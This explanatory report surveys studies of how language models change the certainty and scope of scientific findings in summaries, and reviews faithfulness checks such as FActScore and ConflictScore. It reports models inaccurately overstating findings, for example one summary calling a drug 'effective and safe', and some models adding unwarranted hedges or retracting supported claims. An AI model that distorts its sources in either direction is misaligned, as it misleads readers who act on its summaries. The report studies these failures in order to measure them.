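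With this method, the researchers tested five models on single-sentence findings. The models changed the certainty of 37.5% to 64% of findings when asked for a plain paraphrase, and 44.3% to 75.3% when asked for a newspaper-style version. Journalists changed certainty in 23.9% of the news versions in the same dataset, although they had not worked under the same conditions. Most of the models raised certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it. Larger models still changed certainty often in the newspaper task, with Claude Opus 4.7 doing so for 55.7% of findings and GPT-5.4 for 46.1%.

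When Claude Haiku 4.5 repeatedly paraphrased sentences from radiology reports, it had raised the certainty of 20% of them after one round and 40% after five. With scientific findings, most of the change happened in the first round.

For whole documents, Belem and colleagues added a step that matches each source claim to its counterpart before comparing their certainty. In summarisation and other tasks based on 500 academic abstracts, the models changed the certainty of 15% to 25% of the matched claims, and increases were 3 to 11 times as common as decreases. These figures are closest to what a review team needs, but they are less reliable than the sentence-level ones because the researchers have not yet validated the matching step against human judgement.

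### Recovering the IPCC's confidence levels

Another test uses reviews that print a confidence level beside each finding. Researchers can hide the level, ask a model to infer it and compare the answer with the experts' choice. For *ClimateX*, Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2023) collected 8,094 labelled statements from the IPCC's Sixth Assessment Report and tested models on 300 of them. After seeing four examples, GPT-4 chose the right level for 47% of statements, compared with 36% for three volunteers without scientific training.

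Lacombe and colleagues also numbered the levels from 0 for low to 3 for very high, which shows whether the errors were too high or too low.

| Level that the IPCC assigned | Correct score | GPT-4's average score | Average shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0 | 1.06 | +1.06 |
| Medium | 1 | 1.41 | +0.41 |
| High | 2 | 1.88 | −0.12 |
| Very high | 3 | 1.98 | −1.02 |

GPT-4 overrated the certainty of weak findings and underrated that of the strongest ones. It had only the statements, without the evidence behind them, so it had to rely on their wording and its training. The models did better on the volume published before GPT-3.5's training data ended than on the two later volumes, which suggests that they had partly memorized the report.

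Lu gave models both the 612 conclusions and the evidence passages behind them. The models had to choose between low, medium and high confidence for each conclusion. Always answering "high" would have been right 55% of the time.

| Model | Correct with the evidence | Correct with only the conclusion and its place in the report |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 66% | 57% |
| o3-mini | 65% | 58% |
| GPT-4o | 58% | 41% |

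The evidence helped every model, so memory alone does not explain the results. The models also recognised some of the less common levels, so they were not simply answering "high" every time. The best model still got a third of the conclusions wrong, and Lu does not report whether it tended to choose levels too high or too low. These models are now old, and stronger ones may do better. The results still give a reason to keep the IPCC's labels in a summary, since neither lay readers nor these models could reliably work out a missing label from the rest of the sentence.

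### Calculating the shift

A checker can combine matching and rating into two numbers that measure how a summary changes the certainty of its source's claims. The checker lists the claims in the source, finds each one's counterpart in the summary, and scores both versions on the same certainty scale. The shift is the summary's score minus the source's, so it is positive when the summary is more certain and negative when it is less certain. The mean signed shift is the average of these differences, and the mean absolute shift is their average after removing the minus signs.

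Suppose the solvent review covers three effects besides kidney cancer. The example below uses Cochrane's wording and scores very low certainty as 0, low ("may") as 1, moderate ("probably") as 2 and high (a plain statement) as 3.

| Effect of the solvent | Review | Summary A | Shift | Summary B | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eye irritation | "irritates" (3) | "may irritate" (1) | −2 | "may irritate" (1) | −2 |
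| Headaches | "probably causes" (2) | "probably causes" (2) | 0 | "may cause" (1) | −1 |
| Kidney cancer | "may raise" (1) | "raises" (3) | +2 | "may raise" (1) | 0 |
| Lower fertility | "may reduce" (1) | "may reduce" (1) | 0 | "may reduce" (1) | 0 |
| **Mean signed shift** | | | **0** | | **−0.75** |
| **Mean absolute shift** | | | **1** | | **0.75** |

Summary A presents a doubtful cancer risk as established and an established irritant as doubtful. These two errors cancel in the mean signed shift, which is (−2 + 0 + 2 + 0) ÷ 4 = 0. The mean absolute shift counts both errors and is (2 + 0 + 2 + 0) ÷ 4 = 1, or an average of one level per claim.

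Real results show the same cancellation. In the test by Lacombe and colleagues, GPT-4's signed shift averaged only +0.08 over the four IPCC levels, while the absolute values of the same four shifts averaged 0.65. The average absolute shift across individual statements may be larger still, because their errors also cancel within each level. When Belem and colleagues told models to preserve meaning, add nothing unsupported and keep the original certainty, increases and decreases in certainty became about equally common, but the models still changed the certainty of about 40% of findings. The signed shift is worth reporting because it shows whether a model tends to overstate or understate certainty, but it cannot show that individual claims keep their original certainty.

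Summary A also shows why hedging the wrong claim is an error. The review and the summary each contain "may" twice, so counting hedges would not reveal a difference. But a worker who read the summary might worry too much about cancer and neglect to protect their eyes.

Summary B puts "may" in front of every claim, which misinforms readers about eye irritation, where the evidence is strong. A check that looks only for exaggeration would miss this error because the summary never overstates a claim, and a hedge count would only show that the summary is more cautious than the review. *Saying More Than They Know* (2026) points out that existing work on hedging does not separate "performed hesitancy" from genuine signs of uncertainty. Matching each hedge to the source is one way to tell them apart, because a hedge that the source does not support then counts as a negative shift.

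Even with the mean absolute shift, a summary can score well by hedging every claim. Summary B scores better than Summary A because half of the review's findings are of low certainty. If all of them were, a summary that wrote "may" every time would score perfectly without distinguishing between findings. A fair test therefore needs a review with findings at several levels of certainty. It also needs to compare the summary's score with the score from giving every claim the same level, as Lu did by comparing models with a constant answer of "high".

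The calculation also treats every step on the scale as equal, although moving from "probably" to a plain statement may matter more to a reader than moving from "very uncertain" to "may". Counting how many claims became more certain and how many became less certain avoids that assumption but ignores the size of each change. Claims the summary omits have no shift, so the checker has to count them separately.

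## Do summaries of single papers claim more than the papers do?

A summary of the solvent review can keep every "may" and still overgeneralise by dropping "in highly exposed workers". A measure of certainty would not detect this. In *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) examined 4,900 summaries by ten language models and found that most of the models often made claims broader than the original ones. Some of these changes may be ordinary summarising, so it is less clear how much they mislead readers.

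### What Peters and Chin-Yee counted

Peters and Chin-Yee collected 200 abstracts, working backwards from December 2023. Half came from four general medical journals, including *The Lancet* and the *New England Journal of Medicine*, and half from four journals that cover many fields, including *Nature* and *Science*. The models wrote 4,300 summaries of these abstracts and 600 summaries of 100 full-length clinical study reports from the medical journals.

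The researchers called a text "generalised" if its claims about results contained at least one of three features: a generic statement, the present tense or a recommendation. Otherwise they called it "restricted". A generic statement describes a category without specifying how many of its members it covers. "Children like sweets" could mean some, most or all children. They counted a summary as overgeneralising if it was generalised and its source was restricted.

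| Shift | Original | Summary |
|---|---|---|
| From a specific group to a generic | Among patients having a hip or knee replaced, aspirin led to more blood clots within 90 days than enoxaparin did | "Enoxaparin is more effective than aspirin" at preventing clots after these operations (LLaMA 3.3) |
| From past to present tense | Drinking caffeinated coffee "did not result in" significantly more premature heartbeats than avoiding caffeine | Coffee "does not significantly increase" premature heartbeats (ChatGPT-3.5) |
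| From description to recommendation | Findings on the design of information "have immediate implications for government communicators" | Government communicators "should consider" more formal designs (Claude 2) |

Two experts coded every text. A third researcher, who did not know the source of each text, coded 100 of them by the same criteria. Agreement ranged from 0.79 to 0.95. Ratings of certainty are far less consistent, probably because raters can see a verb's tense but have to judge how certain a sentence sounds.

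### How often the models broadened claims

All ten models summarised the 100 medical abstracts, 20 of which already contained a generalised conclusion. The table shows how many of each model's 100 summaries contained one. Some models received three prompts: a plain request for a summary, one that asked the model to work step by step, and one that warned against introducing inaccuracies. Peters and Chin-Yee chose the four older models in January 2024 and tested the six newer ones in March 2025.

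| Model | Plain request | Step by step | Warning against inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Original abstracts* | *20* | | |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (older) | 34 | 37 | 46 |
| GPT-4 Turbo (older) | 50 | 50 | 56 |
| LLaMA 2 70B (older) | 51 | – | – |
| Claude 2 (older) | 19 | – | – |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 75 | 80 |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41 | – | – |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89 | 76 | 93 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 39 | 24 |
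| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40 | – | – |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 68 | 87 |

The paper's best-known result is that ChatGPT-4o, LLaMA 3.3 and DeepSeek overgeneralised in 26–73% of cases. These figures are the number of generalised summaries minus the 20 abstracts that were already generalised. The lower end comes from DeepSeek's 46 generalised summaries under the plain request (46 − 20 = 26), and the upper end from LLaMA 3.3's 93 under the warning (93 − 20 = 73). Narrowed claims also offset broadened ones in this subtraction. With the plain request, DeepSeek broadened 29 restricted abstracts and narrowed 3 generalised ones, which gives the net figure of 26.

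Utrecht University's press release about the study, *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings*, claims more than the paper does. It says that the models produce "inaccurate conclusions" in up to 73% of cases, but Peters and Chin-Yee tested only whether the conclusions were broader than the source's, not whether the broader conclusions were wrong.

The Claude models broadened claims least, with differences from −1 to 20 percentage points, and none of them differed significantly from the abstracts. The evidence that Claude 3.7 Sonnet avoids broadening claims is weaker than for earlier Claude models. Its results were practically the same as those of ChatGPT-4.5, with 40 generalised summaries to 41 and p-values of 0.064 and 0.047. Peters and Chin-Yee list only ChatGPT-4.5 among the six models that generalised significantly more than the abstracts, although both p-values are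 above the stricter threshold of 0.025 that they had set for this analysis.

Newer models generally did worse than older ones. Part of this trend could come from how the researchers accessed the models. They used most of the newer ones through public chat websites, whose settings the companies do not fully disclose, and several older ones through a programming interface with known settings. But both LLaMA models ran through the interface with the same randomness setting, and the count still rose from 51 to 89. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that the people who rate answers during training may prefer confident, widely applicable ones, but they did not test this explanation.

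### What an odds ratio of 4.85 means

Peters and Chin-Yee compared LLM summaries of the 100 full-length articles with experts' summaries of the same articles, published in *NEJM Journal Watch*, a publication for doctors. The experts' summaries did not contain generalised conclusions significantly more often than the articles themselves. Summaries by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek contained them significantly more often than the articles, and their odds of containing one were 4.85 times those of the experts' summaries (95% interval 3.06 to 7.70). The comparison did not include any Claude model.

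The odds of an event are the number of times it happens divided by the number of times it does not. If experts generalised in 30 of 100 summaries, their odds would be 30 ÷ 70, or 0.43. Odds 4.85 times as high would be 2.08, or about 68 summaries in 100, so the models would generalise a little over twice as often as the experts. If the experts generalised in only 5 of 100, the same odds ratio would mean about 20 for the models, or four times as often. An odds ratio is close to a ratio of frequencies only when the event is rare in both groups.

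Both the paper and the press release nevertheless describe the result as "nearly five times" as likely. The difference is larger for LLaMA 3.3. The paper describes that model's summaries as 39 times more likely than the abstracts to contain generalised conclusions. With the plain request, 89 of 100 LLaMA 3.3 summaries generalised, compared with 20 of 100 abstracts, which is about 4.5 times as often. Even a model that generalised in every summary would have done so only five times as often as the abstracts.

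### Why asking for accuracy may not help

Warning the models not to introduce inaccuracies made overgeneralisation more common, with an odds ratio of 1.90 compared with the plain request (interval 1.11 to 3.26). Across the six models that received both prompts, the number of generalised summaries of medical abstracts rose by about 23%, from 315 to 386 out of 600. DeepSeek accounted for more than half of the net increase, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet's count fell from 31 to 24. Asking the models to work step by step had no significant effect overall.

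Peters and Chin-Yee compare the result to telling people not to think of a pink elephant, which tends to make them think of one, but they acknowledge that this is speculation. They tried only one wording of the warning, and it did not mention scope, tense or the people studied, so a request to preserve those details might have worked better. When Belem and colleagues tested explicit instructions to keep the original certainty, the instructions reduced changes in certainty, though many remained.

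Evidence conflicts on another possible remedy, lowering the model's temperature, which controls how much randomness it uses when choosing each word. Peters and Chin-Yee found that lowering the temperature from 0.7 to 0 cut the odds of a generalised summary by 76%. Belem and colleagues found that always choosing the most probable next word, as a temperature of 0 is meant to do, changed the certainty of findings more often, mainly by increasing it. Generalising changes a finding's scope, not its certainty, so both results could be right. If they are, lowering the temperature is not a general remedy for overclaiming.

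### Is a broader sentence an error?

Grawitch, in *AI Overgeneralizes Science*, accepts that models depart from the wording of abstracts but questions whether this distorts the evidence. Abstracts in elite medical journals are brief, cautious and easy to defend. Readers expect some interpretation in a summary, and scientists routinely generalise in their discussion sections. Grawitch argues that the study has no principled way to separate exaggeration from reasonable inference, so it counts "the intervention reduces anxiety" as an error whenever the authors wrote that participants reported lower anxiety.

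The paper's counts support part of this objection. Peters and Chin-Yee break the shifts down by type for the older models. In all eight combinations of model and prompt, the number of summaries that overgeneralised equals the number that moved from the past to the present tense. This is to be expected, because the researchers define generics as present-tense statements and people usually write recommendations in the present tense too. The overall score for these models is therefore in effect a count of tense changes. Many of these summaries also introduced a generic, but new recommendations were rare, with five in GPT-4 Turbo's 200 summaries under the plain request.

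The type of journal also greatly affected how much the summaries added. Of the 100 abstracts from multidisciplinary journals, 88 were already generalised, compared with 20 of the 100 from medical journals. GPT-4 Turbo's plain summaries contained 30 more generalised conclusions than the medical abstracts but only 3 more than the multidisciplinary ones. A summary can hardly score worse than an abstract that already uses the present tense. Peters and Chin-Yee point out that leading medical journals often prefer the past tense. The newer models summarised only medical texts, so the 26–73% figure applies to sources with an unusually restrained style.

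Peters and Chin-Yee anticipated much of the objection. They grant that broad statements can be justified and useful, and they say they did not judge whether the original authors' generalisations were warranted. They argue that someone who asks for a summary of a text wants to know what the text claims. The original authors may have kept to a narrow claim because they lacked evidence for a broader one, and a reader who sees only the summary cannot tell whether this is so.

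The results for full-length articles give this argument some support. The researchers compared the models' summaries with both the articles and the experts' summaries, and the odds of a generalised conclusion were 6.72 times as high in the models' summaries as in the articles. The experts mostly did not broaden the articles' conclusions, so a short text does not have to generalise. However, they were writing for doctors, and someone writing for the public might have made different choices.

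Some of the changes are much more serious than a change of tense. One clinical trial tested dulaglutide in young people with type 2 diabetes. The published conclusion was that a weekly dose of 0.75 or 1.5 milligrams controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks and had no effect on body mass index. LLaMA 3.3's summary described the drug as "an effective and safe treatment option" for these patients. It left out the dose, the comparison, the duration and the result for body mass index, and it turned a finding about blood sugar into a general statement about safety. That sentence could lead a doctor to act wrongly, which is hard to imagine with the sentence about coffee. The coding gives both summaries the same mark, so the percentages cannot show how many of the changes matter.

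The coding would also need changes before anyone could use it on risk reviews. Cochrane's standard wording, such as "probably decreases diarrhoea", is already in the present tense, which the coding counts as generalised. If a summary dropped "in children under five" from such a sentence, it would widen the claim considerably, but the score would not change because source and summary would both count as generalised. A checker has to compare the populations, doses and periods in the review and the summary directly.

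### How readers interpret generic sentences

Most of the tense changes would be harmless if readers took "reduces" and "reduced" to mean the same thing. In *Generics in science communication*, Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026) tested whether they do with 192 laypeople and 240 people with postgraduate degrees, most of them psychologists or biomedical researchers. They also collected 50 sets of answers from each of two models, ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1.

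The researchers took 18 conclusions from recent papers and wrote each in three forms. The first was a generic, such as "statins reduce the risk of major adverse cardiovascular events". The second put the finding in the past tense, and the third added a hedge, either "might" or "the study suggests that". Each participant saw one form of each conclusion and rated how widely it applied, on a five-point scale from "only to the people studied" to "all people".

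On a five-point scale of how widely a finding applies, people and models together rated past-tense conclusions 0.36 points lower than generics and hedged conclusions 0.30 points lower. Tense therefore affects this judgment, as Peters and Chin-Yee assumed, but only modestly. Respondents also rated past-tense conclusions as slightly more credible, so writers can word their conclusions carefully without losing readers' trust.

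Changing generics to the past tense lowered specialists' ratings more than laypeople's. The drop was about half a point larger for psychologists and about a quarter of a point larger for biomedical researchers. Laypeople rated past-tense conclusions only somewhat lower than generics. This weakens the case for one of the remedies Peters and Chin-Yee proposed, making models report results in the past tense. It would help specialists most, and they already read generics more cautiously than laypeople do. Lay readers probably need an explicit statement of who took part.

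The result for hedged sentences supports Grawitch's side. Peters and Chin-Yee had counted a summary as overgeneralised even if it introduced the broader claim with "the study suggests that", as LLaMA 3.3 did in the full version of its sentence about enoxaparin. The later experiment indicates that readers take hedged conclusions almost as narrowly as past-tense ones. When Peters and colleagues asked which wording would best report a single statistically significant result, 64% of the people who chose one preferred "this study suggests", 16% the past tense and 6% the bare generic. A summary that used the majority's preferred wording could still have been counted as overgeneralised under the 2025 criteria.

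These preferences also count against Grawitch's view, since few readers wanted the unqualified statements that he regards as part of a summary's purpose. ChatGPT-5 chose the bare generic in 52% of its answers, describing it as confident and easy for non-experts to use, while DeepSeek-V3.1 chose it in only 4%. Both models rated generics as more widely applicable than laypeople did, by 0.25 and 0.53 points, which might help explain why models write so many of them. But rating a sentence is a different task from writing a summary, and DeepSeek rarely chose the generic despite rating generics as more widely applicable than laypeople did.

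The experiment is also limited because participants saw single sentences without the surrounding paper, and their ratings may reflect how broad a sentence sounded more than what they believed. The experiment cannot show how often a change of tense would alter a reader's decision.

### Abstracts and discussions

Grawitch's case also depends on authors being most cautious in the abstract and more expansive in the discussion. *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?*, a May 2026 study by Mike Thelwall, suggests the opposite for many fields. Thelwall gave full papers to GPT-OSS 120B, a downloadable OpenAI model, which rated from 1 to 10 how strongly the authors stated their main result in the abstract, the discussion and the conclusions. The analysis covered 14,149 papers from eight journals.

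In six of the journals, which covered agronomy, electronics, mathematics, healthcare, chemistry and sustainability, the model rated the claim as weakest in the discussion. The claim was sometimes strongest in the conclusions and sometimes in the abstract, as in the healthcare and chemistry journals. In the humanities and social science journals, the three sections scored about the same.

If this is right, a model that reads only the abstract can summarise it accurately and still state the result more firmly than the authors do after weighing its limitations. Research agents that read only search snippets run the same risk.

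However, the finding does not settle the dispute with Peters and Chin-Yee. All eight journals belong to one publisher, MDPI, and none is among the elite medical journals whose abstracts Grawitch had in mind. Thelwall used one model and did not compare its ratings with human ones, reasoning that the question was how a model would read the papers. The ratings also measure the strength of the main claim, whereas Grawitch's concern is how far authors extend it. A discussion section can hedge the main result and still speculate about much wider implications, so both descriptions could be true of the same paper.

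Even the full paper can claim more than its evidence supports. James, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *RIGOURATE*, built a system that finds the evidence for a claim in the body of a paper and scores how far the claim overstates it. They developed it with more than 10,000 sets of claims and evidence from two machine-learning conferences. Such a tool addresses overstatement in the paper itself, which comparing a summary with the paper cannot detect.

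### Newer models

All the models that Peters and Chin-Yee tested now have stronger successors, but nobody appears to have repeated their test on models from late 2025 or 2026, so the available evidence on those is indirect. Grawitch tried the three prompts on Peters and Chin-Yee's own article with ChatGPT 5.2 Instant and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which did not reliably produce the same kinds of generalisation. He presents this as an anecdote, and one article cannot establish a rate. *No significant differences between large language model prompting strategies and human experts* tested GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.0, also on a single source, a consensus statement on knee rehabilitation. But *Evaluating large language models for evidence-based clinical question answering* reports that GPT-5 frequently overstated the strength of evidence, and the 2026 models that Belem and colleagues tested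 mostly raised certainty more often than they lowered it.

A model that copies more of a paper's wording does not necessarily preserve the paper's scope. Lyu and Ke (2025), in *Not too long do read*, had five open-weight models, including Llama 4 and DeepSeek-R1, condense about 35,600 biomedical abstracts into very short summaries. Between 33% and 40% of the models' words did not appear in the abstract, compared with 46% for summaries by researchers. The models stayed closer to the text, but a summary can broaden a finding by changing just one word, from "reduced" to "reduces", or by omitting "in adults over 65", which adds no new words.

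Recent GPT models can also make the opposite error by weakening claims. *Defensive Writing in GPT Models* (Liao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) asked twelve models to revise 77 paragraphs from pre-ChatGPT computer science papers so that each would hold up under peer review. A language model then judged whether each original claim had survived. GPT-4o weakened 15% of the claims or limited them to the settings tested. GPT-6 Astra did this to 38% and retracted a further 7.9%. For Claude Opus 5.5, the figures were 12% and 0.4%.

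Liao and colleagues also tried a prompt that asked only for a scientifically accurate paragraph, without mentioning reviewers. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 added about as many unsupported qualifications as with the peer-review prompt, and GPT-6 Astra added about 80% as many. When asked only for polishing, the models added almost none. In this task, asking for accuracy made recent models more cautious, whereas the warning against inaccuracies had made most of the 2025 models' summaries broader.

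Some of the added caution was justified. Two doctoral students compared a sample of claims from GPT-6 Astra's rewrites with the full papers. They agreed that the model was right to change 20 claims, which both considered overstated or contradicted by the results, and wrong to change 4, which both considered well supported. The students also checked 60 added qualifications from three models. Both judged 36 redundant, 16 warranted and 3 wrong.

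Revising a paragraph for submission is a different task from summarising a paper, so these results do not show that current models have stopped overgeneralising. They do suggest that models may err in either direction, so a test of newer models would have to count narrowed claims as well as broadened ones.

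## How can a check detect that a summary hides conflicting studies?

A summary might say "The solvent may raise the risk of kidney cancer in highly exposed workers" and omit two studies that found no increase. The most common automatic check for faithfulness would still pass this summary, because it tests only whether the sources support each claim. A newer check also counts the sources that contradict a claim, but it weights every document equally, which can mislead when studies differ in size and quality.

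### The usual support check

This check follows the method of *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023). A language model splits a text into atomic claims, each containing one piece of information. A search program retrieves passages from a trusted source for each claim, and a language model judges whether they support it. The score is the share of claims the source supports, so a text with eight supported claims out of ten scores 0.8.

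Min and colleagues checked individual claims instead of whole sentences because one sentence often mixes supported and unsupported information, as about 40% of ChatGPT's sentences did in their test. Annotators compared three systems' biographies of 183 people with Wikipedia and found support for 58% of ChatGPT's claims. For each system, the best automatic version of the check came within two percentage points of the annotators' figure.

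The method assumes that nobody could dispute whether the source supports a claim, that all claims matter equally, and that the source does not contradict itself. Wikipedia biographies meet these conditions reasonably well, but the studies in a risk review often don't. Min and colleagues warn that the score does not apply to debatable facts or to sources whose texts frequently conflict. *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version, keeps the same assumptions.

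Most later work has improved how the check extracts claims. According to *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026), SAFE extended the method beyond biographies, rewrote vague claims so that they made sense alone, and removed irrelevant ones. VeriScore's developers argued that removing irrelevant claims also removed many worth checking, and designed their tool to extract only verifiable claims. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) lists VeriFastScore, a faster version from 2025. *DecMetrics* (2025) notes that fact-checking results are sensitive to how a tool divides a text into claims.

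A better way of splitting a summary into claims does not reveal conflicts between sources. *ConflictScore* (Liu, Halfaker and colleagues, 2026) points out that these checks treat all the documents as one source and may count a claim as supported if any document supports it. The one-line summary "The solvent raises kidney cancer risk" contains one claim, which four of the six studies support, so it scores 1 ÷ 1 = 1.0. It would still score 1.0 if five of the six studies had found no increase.

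Some checks miss conflicting studies because of how they calculate their scores. *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes a filter that scores each claim against every retrieved document and keeps the highest score. Adding documents can never lower that maximum, so the claim's score would not fall no matter how many added studies found no effect. The filter also measures similarity of wording and topic, so a study that reports the opposite result in similar words could even produce the highest score.

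Models often miss conflicts when a check gives them all the studies at once and asks whether they conflict. In *Language Bias under Conflicting Information in Multilingual LLMs* (2026), researchers asked models for a person's name after supplying texts that contained two conflicting answers. With about 1,000 words of text, almost every reply gave only one name. The prompt had asked for only a name, but the models still missed a large majority of the conflicts in the settings where the researchers removed that instruction. Kokkas and colleagues found that models detected most contradictions in cancer papers only when given the relevant passages separately.

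### Labelling every claim against every document

ConflictScore therefore compares each claim with one document at a time. A language model labels the document as supporting the claim, contradicting it or irrelevant to it. A claim has conflicting evidence if at least one document supports it and at least one contradicts it. Liu and colleagues calculate two scores from these labels:

- ConflictScore-Count is the share of claims that have conflicting evidence.
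- ConflictScore-Ratio is the average contradicting share. For each claim, this share is the number of contradicting documents divided by the number that either support or contradict it.

Lower scores are better. The table applies the method to the solvent studies.

| Claim | Studies that support it | Studies that contradict it | Contradicting share |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The solvent raises kidney cancer risk." | 4 | 2 | 2/6 = 0.33 |
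| "The solvent does not raise kidney cancer risk." | 2 | 4 | 4/6 = 0.67 |
| "Four studies found a raised risk of kidney cancer and two found none." | 6 | 0 | 0/6 = 0 |

The last claim scores 0 because Liu and colleagues instruct the labelling model to mark a document as supporting a claim if it supports any part of the claim. Each positive study supports the first half of the claim and each null study supports the second half, so no study counts as contradicting it. The rule rewards writers for reporting both groups of studies, even though the studies disagree as much as before.

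This works only if the splitting step keeps the claim whole. Suppose it divides the claim into "Four studies found a raised risk" and "Two studies found no raised risk", and the model labels each study by its own result. The first claim then has a contradicting share of 2/6 and the second 4/6, so the balanced summary would average 0.5, which is worse than the one-sided summary's 0.33. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the score is sensitive to how the tool splits claims, and suggest merging related statements before scoring.

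The partial-support rule also misses some errors. "Two studies found a raised risk and four found none" would score 0 as well, because every study still supports half of it. "Studies are split on whether the solvent is harmful" would also score 0, though it may be false balance if the null studies were too short to detect harm. ConflictScore can show that a summary mentions both sides, but somebody still has to check whether it describes them correctly.

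Labelling every pair of claim and study can take too long, since a summary with 30 claims and a review of 100 studies would need 3,000 comparisons. In that case, Liu and colleagues suggest checking only the most important claims rather than giving the model all the documents at once, which is faster but often less accurate.

### How well the labels detect conflicts

Liu and colleagues assembled ConflictBench, a set of 2,293 claims with documents, to test the labelling step. The documents conflict over 1,280 of the claims but not the other 1,013.

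| Part of ConflictBench | Items | Source of the conflict | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| ContraQA | 798 | Edited passages that contradict the originals | When was the University of Warsaw established? |
| MacNoise (two sets) | 410 | Passages with a false answer, written by a program or a language model | Who wrote *Dreams From My Father*? |
| AmbigDocs | 651 | Ambiguous questions with several plausible answers | What is the population of Cleveland, Wisconsin? |
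| ConflictingQA | 434 | Web pages that take opposite sides | Is infinite scrolling a good web design technique? |

With Gemini 3.5 Flash as the labelling model, 98% of the conflicts the method flagged were genuine (precision), and the method found 90% of all the conflicts (recall). The F1 score, which combines the two, was 0.94. GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 also had F1 scores between 0.93 and 0.94, so the result does not depend on one company's model.

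However, the test is easier than a risk review. More than half of the items come from ContraQA and MacNoise, where a person or program deliberately altered a fact. The rest come from Wikipedia and general web pages. A contradiction between two dates is much easier to spot than one between two cohort studies with different doses and follow-up.

Most items without a conflict are easy too. Except in ConflictingQA, Liu and colleagues made these items by combining a supporting passage with two passages about unrelated questions, so the model only had to recognise those two as irrelevant. A review contains harder cases, such as a study of factory workers and a study of office staff, where both documents are relevant and differ without contradicting each other. False alarms were more common in ConflictingQA, where all the documents concern the question. Gemini 3.5 Flash wrongly reported a conflict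 for 16% of the 79 items without one, and Claude Haiku 4.5 did so for 29%.

Liu and colleagues examined 50 of the errors, about a third of the total. They attributed 28 to wrong or outdated labels in the benchmark, 11 to internally inconsistent documents, 6 to faulty inference and 5 to confusion between people or things. The method's real accuracy may therefore be higher than its score, but the researchers looked only at cases where the model and the benchmark disagreed, so they would have missed cases where both were wrong in the same way.

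The inconsistent documents are the most relevant to risk reviews. One web page reported research suggesting that cats can read human emotions, but concluded that no scientific evidence supports the idea. The benchmark labelled the page as supporting the claim, while the model labelled it as contradicting the claim. A solvent study could pose the same problem if it found a raised risk in heavily exposed workers but not in the others, because one label per document cannot represent both results.

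### Prompts and feedback

Liu and colleagues also used ConflictScore to test whether asking a model for balance makes it report more conflicts. They took 100 questions from ConflictingQA with conflicting web pages and had three models write a three-paragraph report on each question's subject. One prompt did not mention conflict, another told the model to hedge and consider all perspectives, and a third gave detailed rules, such as attributing information to its source and acknowledging conflicting views. The table shows the average share of claims with conflicting evidence.

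| Model | No mention of conflict | Brief request for balance | Detailed rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-Mini | 0.513 | 0.504 | 0.502 |
| GPT-5.4-Nano | 0.527 | 0.510 | 0.512 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.539 | 0.520 | 0.558 |

The brief request lowered the share by less than 0.02 for every model, and the detailed rules made Qwen3-32B's score worse. The prompts may have had little effect, but the splitting problem could also explain the result. Liu and colleagues suggest that the detailed rules led models to write "A reports X; B reports Y", which counts as two one-sided claims even if the report as a whole is balanced. They call the results suggestive. Human ratings of the reports' balance could help decide between the two explanations.

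Telling a model which of its claims had conflicting evidence worked better in a different test, which used TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Each question had two possible answers. Four models answered using ten documents from a web search, applied ConflictScore to their own answers, and then answered again after being shown the conflicts it detected. Their accuracy rose by 1.0 to 4.1 percentage points. It was also 0.8 to 2.2 points higher than with a prompt that only asked them to pay attention to contradictions.

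The models were selective about switching answers. On questions with detected conflicts, they corrected between 37% and 74% of their wrong answers and changed between 1.6% and 3.9% of their right answers to wrong ones. But the comparison prompt gave them only one attempt, so some of the gain could come from having a second try.

TruthfulQA also rewards choosing the right answer, while a summary of a risk review may need to report a disagreement without resolving it. Asked whether chewing gum is illegal in Singapore, one model first answered correctly that only importing and selling it are illegal. After seeing the conflict, it changed its answer to match several documents that wrongly described chewing as illegal. A summariser that did the same would adopt the conclusion of the four positive solvent studies because they outnumber the other two.

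### Why counting studies misleads

Counting the studies on each side of a question is called vote counting. ConflictScore's contradicting share is a form of vote counting because each document counts as one vote. In the Cochrane handbook chapter *Synthesizing and presenting findings using other methods*, McKenzie and Brennan (2024) call vote counting "unacceptable" when the votes depend on statistical significance, which usually means that the 95% confidence interval excludes the value for no effect. Under that rule, a study too small to detect an effect counts as a vote against it.

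Suppose one solvent study reports a relative risk of 1.6, with a 95% interval of 1.05 to 2.4. A second, small study reports 1.1 (0.6 to 2.0), and its abstract states that the solvent did not significantly increase the risk. The second study's interval includes 1.6, so it gives little reason to doubt the first result, but a model would probably label the second study as contradicting the first.

A checker can test for a conflict by comparing the estimates themselves:

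1. Divide one relative risk by the other: 1.6 ÷ 1.1 = 1.45.
2. Find the standard error of each estimate's logarithm, which is (ln upper limit − ln lower limit) ÷ 3.92. This gives 0.21 and 0.31.
3. Combine them: √(0.21² + 0.31²) = 0.37.
4. Calculate the 95% interval for the ratio, which is e raised to the power ln 1.45 ± 1.96 × 0.37. It runs from about 0.7 to 3.0.

The interval includes 1, so chance could easily explain the difference. If a much larger study had reported a relative risk of 1.0 (0.85 to 1.18), the ratio would be 1.6 with an interval of about 1.03 to 2.5, which would be some evidence of a real disagreement. The abstracts of both null studies might contain the same sentence, so a check that labels sentences would treat the two studies alike.

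Significance also varies between studies of the same true effect. According to *The earth is flat (p > 0.05)*, two studies with 80% power (an 80% chance of detecting the effect) will appear to conflict, with only one reaching significance, in about a third of cases (2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32). With six such studies, the chance that at least two miss the effect is about 34%. A split of four significant results and two non-significant ones would therefore not be unusual, even if the solvent raised everyone's risk equally.

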